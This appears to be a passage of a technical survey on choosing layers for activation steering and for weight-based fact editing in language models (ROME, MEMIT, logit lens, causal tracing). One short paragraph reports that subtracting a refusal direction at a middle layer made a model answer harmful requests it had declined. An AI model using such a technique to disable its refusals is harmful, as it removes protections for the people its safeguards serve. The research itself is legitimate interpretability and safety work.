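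Studies add steering vectors at different token positions. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) adds the vector at the last token, while *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) adds it at every token the model generates. The best layer in one set-up may therefore not be the best in the other.

### When the middle layer does nothing

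*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested the middle layer by trying to change answers of "London" to "Paris". In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering at layer 13 left the text unchanged. At layer 22 (counting from zero), the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering also had no effect at layer 8 but worked at layer 13.

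Billa proposes using the logit lens to choose which layer to steer. Each layer's score is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the right answer first at that layer. On five kinds of prompt in Gemma-2-2B, including sums and sequences such as the days of the week, the score was zero up to layer 15 and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. Across layers, the rank correlation between the score and the effect of steering was between 0.63 and 0.92, depending on the model and type of prompt.

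This correlation arises partly because both quantities increase with depth. After Billa controlled for layer number, the pooled correlation in Gemma-2-2B was 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer statistically significant. A simple rule for choosing the steering layer also did nearly as well as the lens. The table shows how much steering at the layer each method chose increased the target word's probability.

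| Type of prompt | Best layer | Highest lens score | Second-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes, such as opposites | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The lens column excludes the final layer. When that layer was included, the lens selected it for geography, but steering there produced only 0.1% of the best effect. The vectors for word changes and analogies average over only four and three prompts with the target answer, respectively, so those two rows are weak evidence.

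The lens probably works because these tests measure the probability of one word. If $C$ stands for the model's output step, and we treat it as roughly linear, then

$$C(x+\alpha s)\approx C(x)+\alpha\,C(s)$$

Steering raises the score of "Paris" if $C(s)$ raises it, and the lens score is high in the layers where states already separate into directions for particular words. The tuned lens, which reads intermediate states more accurately, was worse at choosing the layer for four of the five types. For sequences, its choice gave 47% of the best effect, and for arithmetic it slightly lowered the probability. A failure at layer 13 therefore doesn't mean the model has no information about London there. For sequences, geography and arithmetic, a small trained network first recovered more than half of the answers at layers 1, 7 and 11 respectively, before the lens score passed 10% at layers 19 to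 22. For word changes and analogies, the network found answers no earlier than the lens did.

The lens score also helps to predict which concepts respond to steering at all. Across 24 two-way distinctions, such as Europe or Asia, its highest value correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Much of this correlation comes from concepts for which both values are near zero. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but at least 0.84 in the other three models. For even or odd numbers, the score reached 0.27, but steering did almost nothing because the vector didn't point towards the word "odd".

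Steering at a middle layer works better for behaviours that don't depend on one word. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subtracting a refusal direction had a strong effect from layer 8 upward. Subtracting it at layer 13 led the model to answer harmful requests it had previously declined, but subtracting it at layer 0 did not.

### Choosing a layer by separation

Behaviours such as flattery have no single right token, so the lens score doesn't apply to them. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, instead measure how well the training examples separate along the steering vector. They place each state on a scale where the average example with the behaviour is at +1 and the average example without it is at −1:

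$$\kappa(x)=\frac{2\,(x-\mu)\cdot s}{\|s\|^2},\qquad d'=\frac{2}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2\right)}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are the standard deviations of the two groups on this scale. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the separation score $d'$ is 4 and the groups barely overlap, while if both are 2, $d'$ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Computing the score takes no extra runs, because it uses the same states that were used to build the vector.

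The experiments covered five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A full search covered 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 steered runs per behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest separation score took five runs and gave a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the three highest-scoring layers took 15 runs and gave 97%.

For one behaviour, choosing small immediate rewards over larger later ones, the highest-scoring layer in Gemma-2-9B was 21, halfway through its 42 layers. Steering there raised the share of matching answers from 24% to 98%. No tested layer did better, so the habit of steering at the middle layer would have worked for this behaviour.

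In open-ended answers, the result depended on how Hundia and colleagues built the vector. When they averaged states over the whole response, the top layer gave 89% of the best improvement and the top three gave all of it. When they used only the last token of the response, the top layer gave 33%. Each behaviour had only 32 test prompts, or 50 in the multiple-choice version, so results for single behaviours are imprecise.

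These findings seem to conflict with Billa's study, in which a trained probe separated the two groups with over 93% accuracy at every layer but was a poor guide for sequences. A probe can use any direction in the state, whereas $d'$ measures separation along the steering vector and keeps rising after a probe's accuracy has reached its ceiling. But Hundia and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 31, so they didn't test the early layers, where good separation is most likely to mislead.

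### How the best layer varies

The best layer also depends on the concept. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Sentiment was easiest to steer in the middle to late layers, and flattery in the middle layers. The best layer for toxicity and refusal depended on the model.

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that many reported steering failures come from testing only one fixed layer and strength. They compute the difference in activations between each pair of contrasting prompts at the last prompt token, then average the cosine similarity between all these differences. Strong steering was more likely to be possible at layers where the differences pointed the same way. Across three model families, searching only the 15 best-aligned layers took an average of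 39.8% fewer trials to reach 95% of the best result found. Some concepts remained hard to steer because the useful direction changed from one question to another, so an average vector could not match the useful direction for every question at any layer.

Even for one behaviour in one model, the best layer varies between prompts. Gadgil and colleagues tested this on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40. They measured steerability, which is how quickly the model's preference for the target answer rises as the steering strength increases from −1.5 to 1.5. The best layer for a single prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. Using the best layer for each prompt raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

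Those gains are an upper limit, since the researchers found each prompt's best layer by trying every layer with the target answer known. But the best layer is partly predictable. Using a small network to select the layer from the prompt alone consistently worked better than using a fixed layer, including on prompts unlike those in the network's training.

Searching over layers doesn't make every steering method work. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 11 tasks that included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They tried every layer, and for function vectors also up to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64. Results still varied widely between models, and many models showed no improvement or got worse. The original studies had used only a few models, so their success is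 weak evidence that a new model family has a layer where these vectors work.

### Editing a state that the model computes from

A steering vector can change a model's answer without changing the information the model uses to compute it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, separated these two effects with a task whose rules are fully known. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer model, to read a series of moves and write down the state of a small system after each move. One bit of that state depends on the order of the moves. The rules came from two eight-element mathematical groups, the quaternion group and the dihedral group.

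At layer 12, they edited the model's internal state at the token that gives this bit, leaving the written token as it was. With $\mu_g$ for the average internal state when the system is in state $g$, and $g'$ for the same state with the bit flipped, the edit is

$$\tilde x=x+\Pi\left(\mu_{g'}-\mu_g\right)$$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along 16 directions that distinguish the two values of the bit. If the model computes from the edited value, its next bit should be the result of applying the next move to $g'$. This happened in 80% of cases with the quaternion rules and 91% with the dihedral rules, compared with about 2% for random edits.

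To check whether the edit had simply pushed the model towards a particular answer, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model's next bit changed to match. They also inserted a state from a different run in which the next bit had been the opposite of what the current move required. With the quaternion rules, the model's next bit matched the current move 80% of the time and the bit from the other run 20%. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave similar results.

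Training also affected performance on the editing test. A version trained to give only the final answer performed at chance, although a probe could read the bit perfectly at the edited token in every version. The probe's success is unsurprising because the token itself contains the bit.

Shih and colleagues wrote the new value at layer 12, but attention mostly carried it to other positions about ten layers later. With the quaternion rules, blocking a single attention link in layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the edit's effect. Blocking any other component they tested removed at most 15%. With the dihedral rules, the same link accounted for only 24%, and four links in layers 19, 22, 23 and 25 together accounted for 69%. Edits at layers in between should also work, and edits above layer 22 should mostly fail under the quaternion rules,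 but the researchers report results only for layer 12 and a neighbouring layer.

They then built function vectors for the quaternion task and added them at the same token and layer. These vectors produced the intended next bit in 64% of cases, not far below the edit's 80%. But their change to the state was 2.2 times as large as the edit's and in a mostly different direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25. At most about 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that the successful edit had used. Later layers might still have converted both changes into the same value, so these differences don't prove that the model computed the next bit differently.

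### Large vectors and natural changes

Shih and colleagues also tested function vectors on ordinary word tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt had ten examples, either correct or with the answers shuffled. On the shuffled prompts, the researchers tried to restore the right answer by changing the state at the last position, starting at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. As a reference, they replaced that state with the one from the correct prompt at the starting layer and every layer above it. The table gives the effects of the other interventions as a share of the reference effect.

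| Change at the last position | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt, at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector from another task, same full size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same full size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between the states from the correct and shuffled prompts at the chosen layer. The effective function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Both the same direction at its natural size and the model's own state from the correct prompt had almost no effect.

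The one-layer patch's failure is consistent with other patching experiments. About a quarter of the way up the network, the last position has probably received little information from the examples, and later attention can still bring in information from the shuffled ones. The reference succeeds by design because it includes the top layer. The under-2% result therefore mainly shows that the task information isn't yet decisive at that position and layer.

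Steering still worked there with vectors that the researchers had built from heads in higher layers. To trace what happened to an added vector, they subtracted it at a later layer. In all 14 cases they tested, this removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late, at about layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. Until those late layers, the model had evidently not turned the vector into a task state that could survive without it.

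Successful steering at a layer thus shows that later layers respond to a signal inserted there, but the model may not store the concept or normally compute it at that layer. The size of the vector adds to the doubt, because a state this far from the normal range may trigger responses that ordinary text wouldn't. In Qwen, even the function vector for a different task worked slightly better than the correct one. Stronger evidence for a location would require a change of natural size that later computation uses correctly, as in the layer-12 edit. The word-task experiments covered only one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well, so other vectors may be closer to the model's own states.

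### When a model recovers from steering

Sometimes a model returns to the original question while the steering is still active. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding a direction for an unrelated topic to the models' internal states. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split those states into many separate features. The team adjusted the strength of each direction so that a model's first attempt at an answer was usually poor but still coherent.

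Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time, and there were no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability while being steered towards body positions. It began by describing standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability.

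Most restarts don't require the model to detect the added vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginning to an unsteered copy of the model, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The text alone can be enough to prompt a restart partly because the vector enters at layer 33 of 80, so at every position the layers below it process the off-topic words exactly as they would in an unsteered run on the same text.

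It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The steered model's relevance score rose from 8.7 to 30.4 when it continued from a clean, on-topic passage of the same length, compared with 54.5 when it continued from its own correction. The wording of the correction may be a better guide than a general passage. Internal features may also contribute, since switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%.

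A model's recovery from steering may depend on the layer steered. In Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 33 because recovery was clearer there, although their autoencoder was trained on layer 50. In the 46-layer Gemma-2-27B, they saw more recovery when steering at layer 22 than at layer 34. They suggest that earlier steering leaves the model more layers to process and correct the disturbance.

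This remains tentative because the researchers chose the layers after seeing the results, as they acknowledge. The choice also complicates comparisons between models. Llama-3.3-70B recovered the most, but it was steered at a relative depth of 0.41, compared with about 0.6 for the three smallest models. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma-2-27B rarely recovered even when steered at 0.48. Separating depth from model size would require steering one model at many layers and adjusting the strength at each so that the first attempts are equally poor.

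## How the edited layer changes the result of a weight edit

A patch or a steering vector affects a single run, but a weight edit changes the model's parameters permanently. Researchers mostly use weight edits to replace one stored fact with another, for example to make a model answer "Milan" when asked for the capital of Italy. The best-known methods change MLP matrices in the early-to-middle layers, where causal tracing finds a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name. Later experiments found that edits at many other depths change the answer to the original question about as well, and that tracing hardly predicts which layer will work for a given fact. The choice of layer seems to have more effect on how the model answers paraphrases, related questions and questions about unrelated facts.

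### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues built on their tracing results, treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory. The input to that matrix is a key and the output is a value:

$$k=g\left(W_{\text{in}}\,m\right),\qquad v=W_{\text{out}}\,k$$

At the last token of the subject, the key identifies the subject and the value contains what the layer adds about it. These keys and values are not the ones used in attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes the steps of an edit.

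The method first reads the key $k$ at the last subject token. It then searches for a better value. With the weights fixed, it adds a vector $\delta$ to the MLP's output at that one position and uses gradient descent to make the new answer $o^*$ likely after the prompt $p$:

$$\delta=\arg\min_{\tilde\delta}\;-\log P\left(o^*\mid p,\; v\to v+\tilde\delta\right)$$

The search averages over several random openings placed before the prompt, so that the edit doesn't depend on one context. Finally, the method changes $W_{\text{out}}$ so that $k$ produces the new value, while other keys keep their old values as far as possible. If $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over the keys of ordinary text, estimated from a sample, ROME's update is

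$$\Delta=\frac{\delta\,\left(C^{-1}k\right)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

This is a rank-one matrix, a single column multiplied by a single row. For any other key $k'$, the output changes by

$$\Delta k'=\frac{k'^\top C^{-1}k}{k^\top C^{-1}k}\;\delta$$

Suppose keys have two entries, $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the edited subject has the key (1, 1). The subject then receives all of $\delta$, a position with the key (1, 0) receives 0.2 of it, and a position with the key (0, 1) receives 0.8. The method changes less along the first entry because ordinary text uses that entry more. The edit therefore affects every position of every later prompt, in proportion to how closely the key there resembles the subject's key.

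MEMIT, the successor to ROME, handles many facts at once. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the required changes as the columns of $R$, it uses

$$\Delta=R\,K_1^\top\left(C+K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

This is a compromise between new and old associations, and for the single fact in the example it would produce only 56% of $\delta$. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several neighbouring layers. It finds $\delta$ once, at the highest layer of the range, and then updates the layers from the bottom up. The target for each layer is the remaining change divided by the number of layers left to edit. If the range is layers 4 to 7 and the required change has length 8, the target for layer 4 is 2. If only 1.4 of that reaches layer 7, 6.6 remains and the target for layer 5 is 2.2. The keys need recomputing after each step because an edit in one layer shifts the inputs of the layers above it.

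### The case for early-to-middle layers

The new value enters the model at the end of the subject's name, so it can reach the answer only if attention in a higher layer reads it from that position. This is a reason to edit below the layers in which the last position takes information from the subject. The edit also has to come after the layers that join the pieces of the name, because the key must already identify the whole name. Otherwise, an edit to "Eiffel Tower" would also affect other towers.

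The upper limit on the layer is less strict for a weight edit than for a patch. A patch inserts a state that the model produced on another prompt, whereas the search for $\delta$ can find whatever vector the remaining layers respond to, even if few of their heads still attend to the subject. The architecture rules out an effect only at the last layer.

### Tracing hardly predicts where an edit works

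If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, then a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than one with a weak effect. In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that the 28-layer GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact through the MLPs, five layers at a time, and found that many of the peaks fell in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from ROME's default of layer 6. They then edited each fact separately at layer 6 and at eight layers from 1 to 28, and measured how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

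$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*)-P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1-P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

A rise from 0.02 to 0.51 gives a score of 0.5. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions that predict edit success from the layer, from the tracing effect at that layer, or from both. The table gives the share of variation in edit success that each regression explains.

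| Edit and measure | Layer | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite score | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| ROME, same score on paraphrased prompts | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| MEMIT over five layers, rewrite score | 67.7% | 2.4% | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer, rewrite score | 75.6% | 6.2% | 75.8% |

The 94.7% comes almost entirely from one layer, so it is weaker evidence that the choice of layer matters than it appears. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, where the reported prediction errors imply that it was close to zero. Because nearly every edit at the other layers succeeded, tracing had little variation left to explain. It had much more to explain in the paraphrase scores, where the layer accounts for only 27.9% of the variation, yet it added just 2.4 percentage points. The null result therefore seems real. It also held for GPT-2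 XL, for a second set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

The result concerns differences between facts. Tracing could still pick a reasonable layer on average, which is how Meng and colleagues had used it.

### Why an edit can work away from the fact

A fact might be spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of it. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added only 0.2 points for those facts.

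The null result might also arise because tracing and editing involve different tasks. Tracing starts from a noisy subject and restores the true answer, while editing starts from a clean subject and installs a false one. Hase and colleagues tried four variants of editing that are closer to tracing, such as erasing the fact or strengthening it. The largest gain from adding tracing to the regression was 3.2 points, in the variant that trains the model to give the true answer for a noisy subject. The difference in tasks therefore explains at most a little of the null result.

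Hase and colleagues favour the explanation that an edit overrides what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. This explanation fits ROME's method well, because the search for $\delta$ selects for any vector that produces the new answer despite the other layers. But they still find the explanation puzzling, since models usually depend on receiving information in the right order.

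The override account doesn't explain how a late edit reaches the answer. A patch on the subject usually fails in the upper layers, yet ROME still worked at layer 25 of 28. One explanation is that a weight change acts at every position, including the last one, so a late edit could write the answer there without passing through the subject. If ROME worked this way, it should also succeed in the last layer, but it fails there. This test is imperfect, though, because ROME searches for $\delta$ only at the subject, and in the last layer no value there can change the answer.

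Fine-tuning has no such restriction, because it adjusts the weights using all positions. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned only the last layer of the language model in BLIP2-OPT and Gemma3-4B, two models that answer questions about images. Both then gave the new answer to the edited question 100% of the time, so acting at the last position is enough for a late edit, at least with fine-tuning.

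For ROME, the route through the subject remains the better explanation, because the success of its search depends on that position alone. Any effect the finished matrix has at other positions is a by-product. MEMIT edits in three diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens, also depended heavily on the position that supplied the key and value. Success rates were 91 to 96% with the last subject token, 33 to 65% with the token just after the subject, and 0 to 52% with the answer position. All these edits were in early layers chosen for the subject, so the answer position might do better in later layers. Applying ROME's edited matrix only at the subject, and then only at the other positions, would measure the two routes directly.

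### One good layer or a different one for each fact

If the best layer to edit varied greatly between facts, editing the same layer for every fact would make many edits worse. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) tests this using a refined version of ROME on five datasets. It tries every layer for each fact, averages the best results, and compares that average with the average for the best single layer for the whole dataset, which it calls a golden layer.

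In six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the difference in direct success between the golden layer and the best layer for each fact was not statistically significant. The largest gap was about 0.08, on biographical texts in Gemma3-12B, where the best layer for each fact gave an accuracy of 0.93 and the golden layer 0.85. Most golden layers scored above 0.95. Some of the successes found by picking the best of 32 or 48 attempts for each fact are also due to luck, so using a fixed layer probably lowers accuracy by less than these gaps.

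The golden layer depends on the goal of the edit. The table gives the best layer and its score for ZSRE, a set of factual questions, with layers counted from zero.

| Model and number of layers | Direct question | Rephrased question | Unrelated answers preserved | Question with a further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 48 | 19 (0.999) | 17 (0.884) | 47 (0.996) | 29 (0.484) |
| LLaMA2-7B, 32 | 10 (0.967) | 6 (0.918) | 3 (0.993) | 12 (0.599) |
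| Gemma3-12B, 48 | 18 (0.976) | 40 (0.929) | 11 (0.980) | 22 (0.548) |

In GPT-2 XL, the last layer preserves unrelated answers best, but only because a ROME edit there changes almost nothing. Gemma3-12B is the main exception to the early-to-middle rule. Its best layer for rephrased questions is 40 of 48, and on another dataset its best layer for direct questions is 35. Datta and colleagues conclude that golden layers depend on the model and very little on the data. The best layer for direct questions does vary between datasets, from 4 to 19 in LLaMA2-7B, but this often matters little because accuracy is similar across layers. Edits at three random layers of LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.958 accuracy on the direct ZSRE questions. Random layers of Gemma3-12B averaged only 0.820, so the choice of layer matters more in that model.

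To find a good layer without trial edits, Datta and colleagues compare two gradients at each layer, one for the old answer and one for the new:

$$\phi_L=\sum_{\text{facts}}\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old answer})\cdot\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new answer})$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $\theta_L$ are the parameters of layer $L$. A high score indicates that the layer influences both answers in a similar direction, so a small weight change should be enough. In GPT-2 XL, choosing layers by this score gave overall results that were on average only 1.9% better than choosing them by causal tracing. Tracing is evidently a usable guide when averaged over many facts, even though it fails for single facts.

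Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, assume instead that different facts need different layers. They trained one small network to choose about half of the candidate layers for each edit, and another to compute the weight changes. On Llama-3-8B, the first network tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for questions about singers' voices, and layers 14 and 15 for questions about causes of death.

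The evidence for these preferences is thin, since it comes from 32 questions. The questions within each group have nearly the same wording, so the network may respond more to the type of question than to its subject matter. Across 2,000 questions, the network selected layer 13 in over 88% of cases. Layer 13 is therefore much like a golden layer, with other layers added depending on the question.

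After 8,000 edits in a row, edits to the chosen layers took hold about as often as edits to random layers, but did considerably less damage to other answers.

| Layers changed in Llama-3-8B | New answers correct | Unrelated questions correct | First edits retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for each fact | 82.1% | 48.4% | 75.2% |
| Random, in training and editing | 80.1% | 33.6% | 68.0% |
| Random, in editing only | 81.0% | 30.3% | 69.7% |

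The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. ROME-style edits to one fact at a time succeed at many layers, so always editing the same layer does little harm. When thousands of edits accumulate in the same model, leaving some layers unedited helps. Wang and colleagues didn't compare this with editing one fixed layer, so the benefit may come partly from finding layers that work well in general.

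### Layer sweeps in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models have no causal mask, so the best layers to edit could differ from those in causal models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested edits to a four-layer window at different depths in several diffusion models. The table gives success on direct prompts and then on paraphrases, for 100 facts per model. Layers are counted from zero.

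| Edited layers | LLaDA-1.5 | DiffuLLaMA | DiffuGPT-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 89%, 48% | 93%, 57% | 81%, 41% |
| 2 to 5 | 95%, 57% | 96%, 67% | 81%, 46% |
| 4 to 7 | 95%, 59% | 94%, 58% | 84%, 51% |
| 6 to 9 | 95%, 56% | 91%, 47% | 91%, 52% |
| 8 to 11 | 94%, 53% | 86%, 42% | 89%, 39% |

Within a model, direct success varies by at most 10 points across layer windows, but success on paraphrases varies by up to 25. The best windows in LLaDA and Dream are close to those in ordinary models. In a larger sweep with 500 facts, the best window was layers 4 to 7 in both, compared with layers 1 to 4 in Llama-3-8B and 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B.

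In LLaDA, the layers where tracing was strongest were also the best ones to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in higher layers after the tracing effect had faded. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages across layers, while they tested whether differences between facts predict which edits succeed.

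An edit in the right layer can still fail if the search for $\delta$ leaves out states that the model passes through while generating the answer. The success rate of edits to LLaDA fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers, while Llama-3-8B's fell only from 98% to 89%. LLaDA is a diffusion model and fills in a long answer over several steps, but the search had used only the state in which the whole answer was still masked. Including partly filled answers in the search raised LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers to 73%, with the same layers edited.

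### Late edits and related questions

After Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer, the models answered direct questions perfectly but did badly on other questions about the same image where the edited fact should change the answer. BLIP2-OPT scored 12.6% on these and Gemma3-4B scored 28.0%. One would expect this from an edit that acts at the last position and changes the output for one kind of prompt, while the rest of the model still processes the old fact.

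Gu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which layers a trained editing network changes. The network scored 70.90% on related questions when it changed the last three layers, 75.01% with layers chosen by causal tracing, and 76.25% with layers chosen separately for each input. The choice of layers again made less difference to the edited question itself, where success was 94.8%, 95.2% and 96.0%, respectively.

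The comparison is less reliable than its two-decimal precision suggests. Gu and colleagues label it as Gemma3, but the figures for the last three layers are identical to those they report elsewhere for InternVL3.5, so it is unclear which model they tested. They also give no measure of uncertainty for the gap of about four points. Beating the last three layers is weak evidence for tracing, because those layers are a poor default and a fixed middle layer might have done as well as tracing did.

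### Why an edited model fails two-step questions

A model that has learned a new fact should also be able to use it to answer questions that depend on it. For the ZSRE questions in the table above, editing the best layer gave scores of 0.97 to 0.999 on direct questions but only 0.48 to 0.60 on questions that need one further step. These are the best scores over all layers, so editing a different single layer would not close the gap.

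One possible reason follows from the update formula. Suppose an edit at layer 6 changes the capital of Italy to Milan. On the direct question, the word "Italy" produces the edited key, and the new value enters its state. But the prompt "The capital of the country where Dante was born is" does not contain that word. If the model first represents Italy after layer 12, the edited matrix has already run at that position, on a key from another word. The model then looks up the capital in higher layers that still store Rome. This failure would follow if the second step of such a question relies on facts in the upper layers, as Biran and colleagues propose.

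Moving the edit to layer 20 would make the edited matrix run after Italy has appeared, but this might not help because the key there may differ from the key at the word "Italy". If the overlap in the formula is 0.1, the edit adds only a tenth of the new value. An edit that covers both cases would probably need two keys, one from the direct question in a lower layer and one from a two-step question in a higher layer.

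Edits to the first step can fail differently. If an edit changes Dante's country of birth to Spain, the key matches because the question contains the name "Dante". But $\delta$ was optimized only to produce the output "Spain", and a vector that raises the score of this word doesn't necessarily contain the information later layers need to produce "Madrid".

Editing doesn't cause all of the gap, since unedited models also fail many two-step questions when they know both facts. Gu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between editing a fact and stating it in the prompt. On questions with one further step, Gemma3-4B scored 43.9% when unedited and given the new fact in the prompt, 45.2% after editing with their method, and 21.3% after fine-tuning the last layer. Good edits may therefore work nearly as well as stating the fact in the prompt, while an edit in the last layer works much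 less well.

### Why edited models return to the old fact

An edit can also fail on the original question if the context changes, which Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They describe a Llama-3-8B model edited with ROME to name Donald Trump as US president instead of Joe Biden. It answered the plain prompt correctly, but when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first, it answered "Joe Biden" again.

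Xie and colleagues tested three kinds of opening before the prompt: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, a repetition of the old answer, and a question containing it. ROME succeeded on every plain prompt, but with an opening added, the model returned to the old answer in 38 to 62% of cases, depending on the kind of opening. The range was 37 to 53% for MEMIT and 35 to 73% for AlphaEdit, which restricts MEMIT's update to protect other facts. They built the test set from cases that showed the effect, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in ordinary use.

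To find where the reversal happens, they patched states from the run with the misleading opening into the run without it. At the last subject token, patches in the earlier layers lowered the probability of the new answer. At the last position, patches in the later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. The logit lens results were consistent with this. With the misleading opening, the new answer was weaker at the subject in about layers 5 to 15, though it still ranked above the old one in the earlier layers. Some attention layers near the top then raised the old answer at the last position, while the MLPs there lowered it.

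The update formula may explain why the new answer is weaker at the subject. Attention in the lowest layers mixes the opening into the subject's state, which changes its key, and a key less similar to the one used in the edit receives less of the new value. The search uses random openings to make the edit robust to ordinary variation in context, but they probably don't make it robust to text that repeats the old answer.

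Xie and colleagues conclude that certain attention heads in the later layers encode the old fact in their output matrices. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that some heads link a subject directly to an attribute. An edit to an early MLP doesn't change those heads. But the opening also contains the old answer, so heads that copy words from the prompt could make that answer more likely without storing anything about the presidency. An opening that names another wrong person would help to distinguish copying from stored knowledge. If the model named that person about as often as it gives the old answer, copying would explain most of the reversal, and editing more layers would do little to prevent it.
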